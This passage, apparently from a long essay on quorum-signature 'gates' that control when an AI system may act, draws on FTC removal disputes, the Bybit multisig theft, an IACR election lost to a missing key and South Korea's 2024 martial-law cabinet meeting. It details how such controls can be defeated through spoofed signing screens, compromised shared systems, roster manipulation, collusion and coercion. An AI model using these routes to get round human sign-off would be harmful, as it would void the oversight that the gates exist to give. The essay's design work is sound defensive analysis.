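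The gate should use its own clock for this test, because a former member who still has a key can backdate a signature. It should also let members withdraw their approval until it accepts the order, because the judges' freedom to change their minds was part of the Court's reasoning. After that, a signer's death or retirement should not affect the order, so account 4417 stays suspended until 21 December even if A dies on the 8th.

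*Yovino* applies to US federal courts, and other bodies may complete their decisions earlier. If a commission's decision is final when the chair announces the vote, A's death after the announcement but before signing does not change the decision's legal status, but it leaves the gate one signature short. German courts deal with a missing signature by adding a signed note explaining why the judge could not sign. The designer has to find out which event completes the decision and make the gate check who was a member at that moment.

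A gate can't detect a member's death by itself, so someone has to report it. Until then, the dead member's signature would still count. This risk grows the longer it takes to collect all the signatures.

### A commissioner removed and reinstated

People rarely dispute the date of a member's death, but they may dispute whether a removal was lawful. On 18 March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president's email gave a different reason, that their service was "inconsistent with my Administration's priorities", according to MediaPost's *Ousted FTC Commissioners Sue For Reinstatement*.

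Bedoya and Slaughter sued, saying in their complaint that they had lost their email accounts and access to their offices, had been told to return their equipment, and were now listed on the FTC's website as "Former Commissioners". CyberScoop reported that the defendants included the FTC's chair and its executive director. Bedoya resigned in June, citing three months without income, but Slaughter continued.

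If the FTC had used a signature gate whose roster its own management controlled, Slaughter's key would have followed this course:

| Date | Event | Who could have switched the key off |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | The president dismisses Slaughter | FTC management, before any court had ruled |
| 17 July 2025 | A district court orders reinstatement | Nobody lawfully |
| Within days | The appeals court suspends that order | FTC management, relying on the suspension |
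| 2 September 2025 | The appeals court reinstates Slaughter, 2–1 | Nobody lawfully |
| 8 September 2025 | Chief Justice Roberts suspends the reinstatement | FTC management, relying on Roberts's order |
| 22 September 2025 | The full Supreme Court extends the suspension | FTC management, relying on the Court's order |
| 29 June 2026 | The Supreme Court upholds the removal, 6–3 | FTC management, on the president's instruction |

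EPIC's *FTC Commissioner Slaughter Reinstated by Court* (2025) reports that the July ruling declared Slaughter "a rightful member" and barred FTC officials from interfering with a commissioner's duties. But staff who can add a key to a roster can usually remove it, whatever a court has ordered. Such a list can change quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Removed for the Second Time* (2025) reports that Slaughter's profile returned to the agency's website after the July ruling, but that by 28 July the page again listed her as a "Former Commissioner".

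Resharing would have suited this dispute badly because the other commissioners would have had to run a joint procedure each time a court ruling changed Slaughter's status, and she would have kept an old share whenever she left. With a roster, each change requires only a new version. If the courts sign their orders, the gate can check each change of membership against the order that justifies it.

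### Signatures from disputed members

A gate also needs a rule for the weeks before any court has ruled on a removal. When the president removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, lower courts put both back. A Supreme Court majority suspended those orders in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). It thought that letting a removed officer keep using executive power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly removed one out, and it wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements.

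Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the Court's order was itself disruptive, because Wilcox and Harris were back at work. She thought the public's interest in boards that work as Congress designed them was more at stake than the officials' wish to serve. If a gate counts an approval from someone who no longer holds office, the order may be void, and if it ignores a lawful member, the wrong majority may win.

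The example commission could mark a contested member as "disputed". The gate would accept an order with three approvals from undisputed members and hold any order that needs a disputed member's approval to reach three. This would have worked tolerably at the FTC, where three other commissioners remained. However, each dispute has the effect of a no vote, because the order still needs three approvals from undisputed members. If an email from the president is enough to create a dispute, the president can stop the commission from acting by sending three.

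The gate should therefore mark a member as disputed only for a short time, perhaps a week, and then follow the latest court order. If there is no order, it would have to follow the law as it stands. In March 2025 the law would have favoured Slaughter, because the Supreme Court had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* fifteen months later, so a gate can apply current law correctly and still reach a result that the Court later rejects.

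### Different results for the FTC and the Federal Reserve

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the FTC uses executive power and that the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will. It did not decide whether the same applies to other agencies. But dozens have similar protections against removal, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as "on precarious legal footing".

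The same day, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Trump had tried to remove Cook in August 2025, alleging that Cook committed mortgage fraud before being appointed. Bomboy (2026) describes the 5–4 ruling as narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. By law, a president can remove a governor only for cause, and the majority found that Cook was entitled to respond before being removed. Cook remains in office while the case continues but may still be removed.

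Gates at the two agencies would thus have to treat similar letters from the same president differently. At the FTC, a genuine removal letter is now enough to take a member off the roster. At the Federal Reserve, the gate would also need evidence that the governor had received a hearing, and would have to comply with the court's injunction in the meantime.

*Slaughter* also reduces the value of joint signatures in the agencies it covers, because a president can now dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. Dissenting justices predicted that the ruling would cause chaos for lower courts and agencies. Supporters would reply that voters can hold a president accountable for an agency only if the president controls it, and that a signature requirement that made commissioners hard to replace would therefore be a defect.

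### Who should sign the roster

Whoever controls the roster can create a majority without persuading any member to change their vote. If A and B want to pass an order that C, D and E oppose, they only need to replace one opponent with an ally.

The appointing authority is the natural choice to control the roster, because it already decides who holds office. After *Slaughter*, a roster that ignored a president's valid dismissal of an FTC commissioner would be wrong. But appointments usually require more than one person's consent. Pete Marocco, who took over the Inter-American Foundation at a meeting he attended alone, had never been confirmed by the Senate. Requiring the Senate's signature on every new entry would have kept him off the roster, but it would not have stopped the White House from removing everyone else.

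The body could control its own roster, as The Update Framework's rules would allow, so that outsiders could not install a false member. But any three members of the commission could sign a roster that replaced the other two, and a dismissed member would keep a key until three colleagues signed a new list. A proposal for the framework called *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)* would let key holders replace their own keys without asking whoever appointed them. That is convenient when a member gets a new phone, but it would also let a commissioner pass the seat to someone else by naming that person's key.

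A court is the most independent of the possible signers and the right one to settle disputes, but it is too slow to handle every appointment, and its rulings can be reversed, as Slaughter's case shows. When the Supreme Court took that case, it also asked the parties whether a court may prevent a removal from office at all.

The safest arrangement divides the work. For the example commission, it could look like this:

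- A new member needs signatures from the appointing authority, from whoever must confirm the appointment, and from a registrar who has checked the member's key in person.
- A member who resigns can sign their own removal.
- A dismissal needs the appointing authority's signature and a stated legal ground. The registrar notifies the member before the gate applies it.
- A court can suspend or reverse any change with its own signature.
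- The gate records every version, and the registrar publishes it.

The registrar should only check that the right people signed an appointment or dismissal, and should have no power to refuse a valid one. Delaying a dismissal by a few days would give the member time to reach a court, but the law may not allow the delay. For example, software can't give FTC commissioners a protection against dismissal that Congress may not give them.

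Requiring several signatures also makes it easier to block a change. If the Senate's clerk refuses to sign, a confirmed member can't start work. Keeping out a real member is usually less harmful than letting in a false one, but a court should be able to order the registrar to go ahead without the missing signature.

### When too few members remain to sign the handover

Both procedures assume that enough old members are available. If three of the commission's five seats fall vacant before anyone signs a new roster, the gate will reject every roster the two remaining members sign. The problem would remain even if the president and the Senate filled all three seats the next day.

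If three shares of a shared key are missing, the remaining members cannot recover the key. Every gate then needs a new public key, unless a former member ignored the instruction to delete their share and can supply it.

Such shortages have been common recently. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has lacked the four members it needs since 1 May 2025. Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, reports that staff still review campaign reports and accept complaints, but that the commission cannot resolve enforcement matters, make rules or issue advisory opinions. Its two nominees had still not taken office in early December 2026. If changing the FEC's key roster required signatures from four existing key holders, those nominees could take office and still be unable to sign orders.

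The National Labor Relations Board needs three members for a quorum, but by the end of 2025 it had only one, David Prouty. *The NLRB in April 2026* (Mier, 2026) reports that two more joined on 7 January 2026, giving the board exactly three. Prouty's term ran only to August 2026. By April the White House had nominated Prouty for another term and James Macy for a vacant seat, so the board would keep its quorum after August only if the Senate confirmed at least one of them. In its first published decision after regaining a quorum, the board said its regional directors could keep using delegated powers even if it lost the quorum again.

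The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. It had no members between 2019 and 2022. In the spring of 2025, Harris's removal and a colleague's retirement left it with one member, and it regained a quorum that October when a second joined.

The Election Assistance Commission, which supports state and local election officials, lost its last three members on 9 July 2026. The White House dismissed two and let the third resign, citing the *Slaughter* decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) notes that the agency needs three votes to act and that all its seats were also empty from December 2011 to January 2015.

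Some vacancies are deliberate. A president can dismiss members or nominate nobody, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can deny an agency a quorum by withholding its consent to nominees. A recovery procedure must therefore work without the old members, but not let one person empty the body and then refill it.

The Update Framework offers only a last resort. If attackers obtain enough top-level keys to sign a new list, the developers have to replace the keys through some other channel. A commission with too few members could do the same, with the registrar and a court jointly signing a recovery roster. The gate should accept it only under these conditions:

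- The current roster shows fewer members in office than a handover requires.
- Every new member has the usual signatures for an appointment.
- The registrar has announced the change publicly several days earlier.
- The people who sign the recovery roster gain no power to issue orders themselves.

The gate should not count dismissed members' signatures on a new roster, even though The Update Framework would accept signatures from any key on the old list. Otherwise three dismissed commissioners could sign a roster naming their friends. Members who know they are leaving should sign the next roster while they are still in office.

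The commission must adopt its recovery rules while it still has a quorum. After regaining its quorum in 2015, the Election Assistance Commission adopted a policy that sets out who takes over if the executive director leaves while there are no commissioners, and reserves policymaking for the commissioners. A gate could divide authority the same way, letting staff keep the AI system's routine work running but rejecting any new order to suspend an account.

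## Lost keys, misled signers and staged meetings

A commission with all five seats filled can still fall short of three signatures if one member has left a phone in a taxi, another is on a long flight and a third is in hospital. It can also end up with three valid signatures on an order its members never meant to give. Requiring three of five signatures protects well against lost keys and against thieves who steal keys one at a time, but it does little against a screen that shows signers the wrong order and almost nothing against a staged meeting.

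### An election that nobody could count

Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) voted online from 17 October to 16 November 2025 for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). The voting system, Helios, encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting required all three parts, so that no two trustees could fix the result or read individual votes. When the voting ended, one trustee had permanently lost their part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

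The association annulled the election and began a new one on 21 November. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The trustee who had lost the key resigned, and heise online's *WTF* reports that the association promised a fixed procedure for handling keys.

The new rule gives up some of the original protection, because two trustees can now do together what the old rule prevented. In return, the election is much less likely to fail. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, an election that needed all three would fail 14% of the time, and one that needed any two would fail 0.7% of the time. A threshold key is also harder to set up. According to the abstract of a paper on election trustees posted by IACR (2024), one of the few published methods for creating such a key jointly is insecure.

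The trustees' keys decrypted votes, so losing one was worse than losing a key that signs orders. Members had already encrypted their ballots, and no replacement key could open them. If B loses a signing key, the commission can add B's new key to the roster, and B can sign the next order. The loss becomes permanent only if too few members can sign the new roster, for example when most seats are vacant.

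A lost key usually goes unnoticed until someone needs it. The commission could ask every member to sign a harmless test message each week, so that B discovers the missing phone before an emergency, such as when someone is about to empty account 4417.

### What a threshold does to the odds

Suppose that each of the five members is able to sign on a given day with probability 0.95, and that a thief steals each member's key in a given year with probability 0.02. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that one member's bad luck has no effect on another's. If the order needs all five signatures, the chance that someone is unavailable is:

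1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If it needs three, the commission is stuck only when three or more members are unavailable:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

The same formula gives the chance that thieves obtain at least three keys:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.008%

Now add a 1% chance that one shared system exposes every key at once. It could be a faulty update for a phone that all five members use, a common backup service, or an administrator who can reset everyone's device. The chance of losing at least three keys becomes:

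0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00008 = 1.0%

| Signatures required | Too few members available | Enough keys stolen separately | Enough keys stolen, including the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.00008% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | under 0.000001% | 1.0% |

With a threshold of three, the shared system makes a successful theft about 130 times as likely. Raising the threshold to five hardly helps and would leave the commission unable to act on more than a fifth of days. For separate thefts to add as much risk as the shared system, each member's risk would have to rise from 2% to more than 10%.

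Breaking up the shared system is better. Suppose that A and B use one supplier's devices, C and D another's, and E a third's, and that each supplier has a 1% chance of exposing its customers' keys. No single supplier can then expose three keys, and the total risk falls from 1.0% to about 0.15%. Most of the remaining risk is that one supplier exposes its customers' keys in the same year that a thief steals another member's key. The suppliers also have to be independent, so using three brands of phone that run the same signing app would not be enough.

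If every member kept a spare key in a safe, thieves would have two targets per member, and the chance of three members losing a key to separate thefts would rise from 0.008% to about 0.06%. That is still far below the shared risk, so a spare is probably worth having, as long as the gate never counts one member's two keys as two people.

A stolen key can be harder to notice than a lost one, because a thief may copy it and leave the original in place. Whenever the gate accepts an order, it should therefore notify all five members through a different service from the one that collects signatures. If C learns at 10:10 of an approval that C never gave, the bank can lift the suspension the same morning.

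### Several signers, one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded by then. Bybit required at least three people to approve such a transaction, and the required number approved this one.

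Bybit's staff believed they were making a routine transfer from an offline wallet to an online one. They used Safe{Wallet}, another company's software for collecting several signatures. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports the findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. Attackers had apparently taken over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to insert malicious code aimed at Bybit's signers. The signers saw one transaction on their screens but approved another, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

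Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays his account that every signer saw the correct destination address on screen and that the web address was genuine. A fourth and a fifth signer would have seen the same false page. In the table's terms, the wallet software was the shared system.

The commission would have the same weakness if its members read orders on the secretary's web page and their devices signed whatever the page sent. A hacker could make the page show account 4417 but send 4471 to the devices, and an order to freeze a stranger's account would reach the gate with three valid signatures.

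Each member's device should therefore display the order from the data it is about to sign, without relying on the page. This is easier for the commission than it was for Bybit, because the order consists of a dozen short fields with fixed meanings. The Bybit transaction changed the program that controlled the wallet, and few people could judge such a change from a small screen. The members also need to check the account number on the device against the case file. If the only copy of the file is on the same hacked server, the attacker could have changed the number there too.

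Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft covers a related trick, in which a dishonest organiser shows different members different versions. Schrock recommends that the software flag any differences in what members signed and show later signers what earlier ones decided. Members in the same room could simply read out the first eight characters of the hash on their devices. Neither method would have helped at Bybit, where all the signers saw the same false description.

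Bybit's signers needed a check that did not depend on the wallet company's page. A colleague outside the group could have opened the transaction in different software and read its effect to them over the telephone. A rule limiting the offline wallet to sending funds to listed addresses would also have stopped the theft, if it ran somewhere the attackers could not change it. The commission's gate can similarly refuse anything except a suspension, but it would not detect that 4471 is the wrong account. An official with a separate copy of the case file would have to check the number before the gate acts.

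A member who notices the wrong number should raise an alarm as well as refuse to sign. Suppose a hacked server sends the false order to five members in turn, and each has an even chance of spotting the error. If those who notice it only refuse to sign, the server collects the three signatures it needs half the time. If any of them can halt the order, the server succeeds only when the first three all miss the error, which happens one time in eight. The halt should last only until someone outside the commission has compared the texts, perhaps an hour. Otherwise, a member who lost the vote could use false alarms as a veto.

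Members who share an AI assistant run a similar risk. If all five ask the same model to summarise the order and the summary is wrong, all five approvals depend on the same error.

### Approvals that nobody reads

An accurate screen doesn't help if the member doesn't look at it. Schrock warns that adding signers can make this worse, because they share responsibility and none of them feels decisive, and recommends quorums only for rare actions with serious consequences. The draft presents this as design guidance and gives no data on how often the problem occurs.

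The best-known measurements of diffused responsibility come from emergencies. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, at least one would go 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), so the group would be no more likely to get help than one person who was listening alone.

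Nobody should apply these percentages to commissioners, because reading an order at a desk is very different from hearing a stranger in distress. But the arithmetic holds for any group of signers. If a sole approver would catch 80% of mistakes, and one objection is enough to stop an order, three approvers do better than one only if each still catches more than about 42%.

Schrock proposes keeping a record of when each member received the request, first opened it and approved it. If C opened a nine-page decision at 10:07:00 and signed it at 10:07:04, C did not read it on that device. A bank could refuse to rely on approvals given that fast. But the record comes from the server that collects the signatures, so whoever runs the server can invent the times. If the operator had to sign the record, others could detect later changes, but not times that were false from the start. Members can also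 satisfy a minimum reading time by leaving the document open without reading it.

The commission would learn more by testing its members. A few times a year, the ethics official could slip in an order with the wrong account number and count how many members sign it. The test order would have to name an AI system that doesn't exist, so every gate would reject it. The results might embarrass the members, but the commission could then compare its own measured error rate with that of a single official.

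Members are more likely to read each order if they sign ten a year rather than ten a day. If the commission has to approve hundreds of suspensions a month, it should probably delegate the minor ones, where the law allows it, and require three signatures only for important accounts.

### Members who know what they are signing

No display can help when members understand an unlawful order and approve it anyway. Schrock says that a quorum does not defeat collusion among enough members, coercion of all of them at once, or one person who controls several enrolled identities. Better identity checks at enrolment can prevent only the last of these.

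How much the threshold helps against collusion depends on how many members are willing. Suppose that each member would independently go along with an unlawful order with the same probability:

| Chance that each member agrees | One designated official signs | Any three of five sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

Joint signatures protect a mostly honest commission from a few corrupt members. In a mostly corrupt commission, they make an unlawful order more likely to pass than if a single official had to sign it, because the chair can proceed without the one or two members who refuse, while a sole signer's refusal would block the order.

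Members don't decide independently. A chair who wants a third signature can mention that two colleagues have already signed, and if the software shows earlier approvals, as Schrock recommends, members can see this without being told.

Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch them off but silently calls for help. A signing device could work the same way. C would enter the second code, the device would show the usual confirmation, and the gate would hold the order and alert a person. This might protect C from a gunman who leaves after two minutes, but it is much weaker against a government that can wait to see whether the payments stop and question C if they continue.

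Most pressure on signers is less extreme than a threat at gunpoint. A minister may fear losing their job, or may have ten minutes to decide while the president waits in the next room. A second code does little to help a minister who has not yet decided whether to resist.

### The cabinet meeting of 3 December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted within hours to end martial law. The constitution requires the State Council, the Korean cabinet, to deliberate before such a declaration. The president's official acts must also be in writing, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned must countersign them, as the constitutional law blog I-CONnect explains.

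The council then had 21 seats and needed a majority, 11, for a quorum. Prosecutors said that Yoon at first called only six members and did not plan a formal meeting, then called more to reach the quorum after the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, suggested it. Yoon testified that he had planned a cabinet meeting before Han proposed one, and was charged with perjury for saying so. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that the acquittal became final on 26 November 2026, because suspicion alone cannot establish guilt. Almost two years after the meeting, it was therefore still unproven whether it had been Yoon's idea or Han's.

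The presidential office later said the meeting lasted five minutes, from 10:17 to 10:22 p.m. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In its ruling, which the Korean Cultural Center's *SPECIAL NOTE* reprints in the Korea Herald's translation, the court found that Yoon "briefly explained the purpose" of martial law to Han and nine other members. With Yoon, that made exactly 11 people. Yoon gave them no details and no chance to state their opinions, so the court found it hard to see that any deliberation had taken place. He also declared martial law without the required signatures.

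People then tried to repair the record. Han pressed cabinet members to sign after the declaration, and later signed a proclamation drawn up after martial law had ended. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that Han then had an official destroy the proclamation for fear of controversy.

Criminal courts have since considered both men's roles. In January 2026 a trial judge said that the duty to deliberate exists to check unilateral decisions by the president, and that Yoon had notified only some cabinet members, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-president sentenced to 5 years in prison in first martial law-linked ruling* (2026). An appeals court raised the sentence from five years to seven, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 9 July. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the convictions cover the falsified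 proclamation, the use of security forces to resist arrest, and the violation of cabinet members' right to deliberate. Nine of those members were called too late or not at all.

The trial court sentenced Han to 23 years, partly for convening only the minimum number of ministers needed to make the declaration formally valid, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026). An appeals court reduced the sentence to 15 years. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the part of the ruling about the quorum by nine votes to three, upheld the findings on what Han did after the declaration, and sent the case back for a new sentence.

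The judges disagreed about what it means when an official follows the procedure, 최 (2026) reports in *대법, '한덕수 사건' 파기환송…"계엄 전 내란 가담 증명 부족* for the Korean news site iNews24. The majority thought that Yoon's haste, not Han's suggestion, had reduced the meeting to a formality. It also worried that punishing Han for the suggestion would discourage future officials from asking for a cabinet meeting. The three dissenters replied that a president who seizes power from within makes each step look like ordinary government business, so following the legal procedure cannot show whether an official was doing the job or joining the plot.

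### What a gate would have seen

Suppose that an AI system had controlled something the declaration needed, such as the transport of troops, and that a gate had required the signatures prescribed by Korean law. It would have caught some of these defects:

| Defect on 3 December | Caught by checking signatures? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No countersignatures before the declaration | Yes | – |
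| Proclamation signed afterwards | Yes, if the gate uses its own clock | – |
| Proclamation destroyed | Yes, if the gate keeps the hash | Copies and witnesses |
| Nine members not called in time | No | A delivery record of every notice |
| No deliberation | No | Minutes, a recording, members' statements |
| Pressure to sign | No | Testimony, possibly a second code |

The missing countersignatures are the clearest case. The gate would have blocked the order until Han and the responsible ministers had signed, and a signature several days later could not have unblocked it retroactively. The block might have mattered, because the Supreme Court majority believed that Han had opposed martial law that evening. But Han signed a few days later, when there was less to gain from it, so he might not have refused in Yoon's office.

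The State Council deliberates on martial law, but its opinion doesn't bind the president, so a gate that required 11 approvals would have given the cabinet a veto that the constitution does not. The gate could instead have required each member present to sign a statement such as "I received the draft at 9:00, I could speak, and the council discussed it." After a five-minute briefing, this would have been false, and Yoon would have needed ten other people to sign it anyway. Some of them had objected to martial law, according to Choi, and might have refused to sign a false statement, but others would have signed without reading it.

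Selective invitations are easier to detect than an empty discussion. The gate could check with a separate notification service that every member on the roster received the same notice at least an hour before the council met. It would require proof of delivery, not attendance, so members could not block an order by staying away. With that notice, the nine who heard nothing or heard too late would have had time to come or to telephone the speaker of the National Assembly. A country under missile attack can't wait an hour, so emergencies would need a shorter procedure. Because a president could invent an emergency to skip the notice, orders issued that way would need to expire quickly, like the one-member order to freeze an account overnight.

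An hour's notice gives members a chance to deliberate but doesn't make them do so. They could sit in silence for the hour and then sign. A recording would show this, but few cabinets would agree to be recorded, and members might say less if they were.

The Supreme Court majority's worry also applies to a gate. If every signature made the signer liable for the result, a cautious minister would stay away from a meeting that looked suspicious, leaving it to the president's closest allies. The attestation should therefore let a minister record "I attended and objected", so that one who comes to argue does not look like an accomplice.

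### Whether named signatures are worth having anyway

Schrock argues that signatures make collusion and coercion attributable, which may deter some people and gives investigators somewhere to start. The Korean cases partly support this. Prosecutors relied on witnesses and on security camera footage from the presidential office, which they played at Han's trial. The perjury case depended on when Yoon had first planned a meeting. A log of the notices would have shown who was called and when, though not what Yoon intended, and several ministers might not have been asked to recall those details.

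A signing log deters ministers from signing only if they think the president might lose. Yoon's prosecutors could use the evidence because martial law failed within hours and the courts remained free. If it had succeeded, Yoon could have used the signed objections in the same log to identify ministers to dismiss or arrest. A copy held abroad or by a court would preserve the evidence for a later government but would not protect anyone in the meantime. Ministers who expect the president to win therefore have a reason to sign.

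Requiring signatures also increases the number of people who must comply. With countersignatures, Yoon would have needed at least Han and the defence minister to sign beforehand. With attestations, he would have needed ten colleagues. These requirements are real obstacles for someone acting on impulse, but smaller ones for a president who prepares, since the president chooses the ministers and can spend a year replacing the reluctant ones.

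Martial law also needed the cooperation of many more people than ten ministers. The Constitutional Court credited the National Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively, none of whom was on any roster of signers. If AI systems had blockaded the building and acted on any order with valid signatures, the only check left inside the government would have been the reluctance of the people in Yoon's office.

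Changing the default would protect better than requiring more cabinet signatures. Under Korean law, martial law continues until the National Assembly demands its end, so Yoon had a reason to keep lawmakers out of the building. A gate could instead let an emergency order lapse after six hours unless the Assembly confirmed it, with the speaker and the leaders of at least two parties signing the result. Keeping lawmakers out would then end the order instead of prolonging it. In an invasion, an enemy that scattered the lawmakers could end martial law the same way, so the rule would need an exception for foreign attacks, which would also require signatures.
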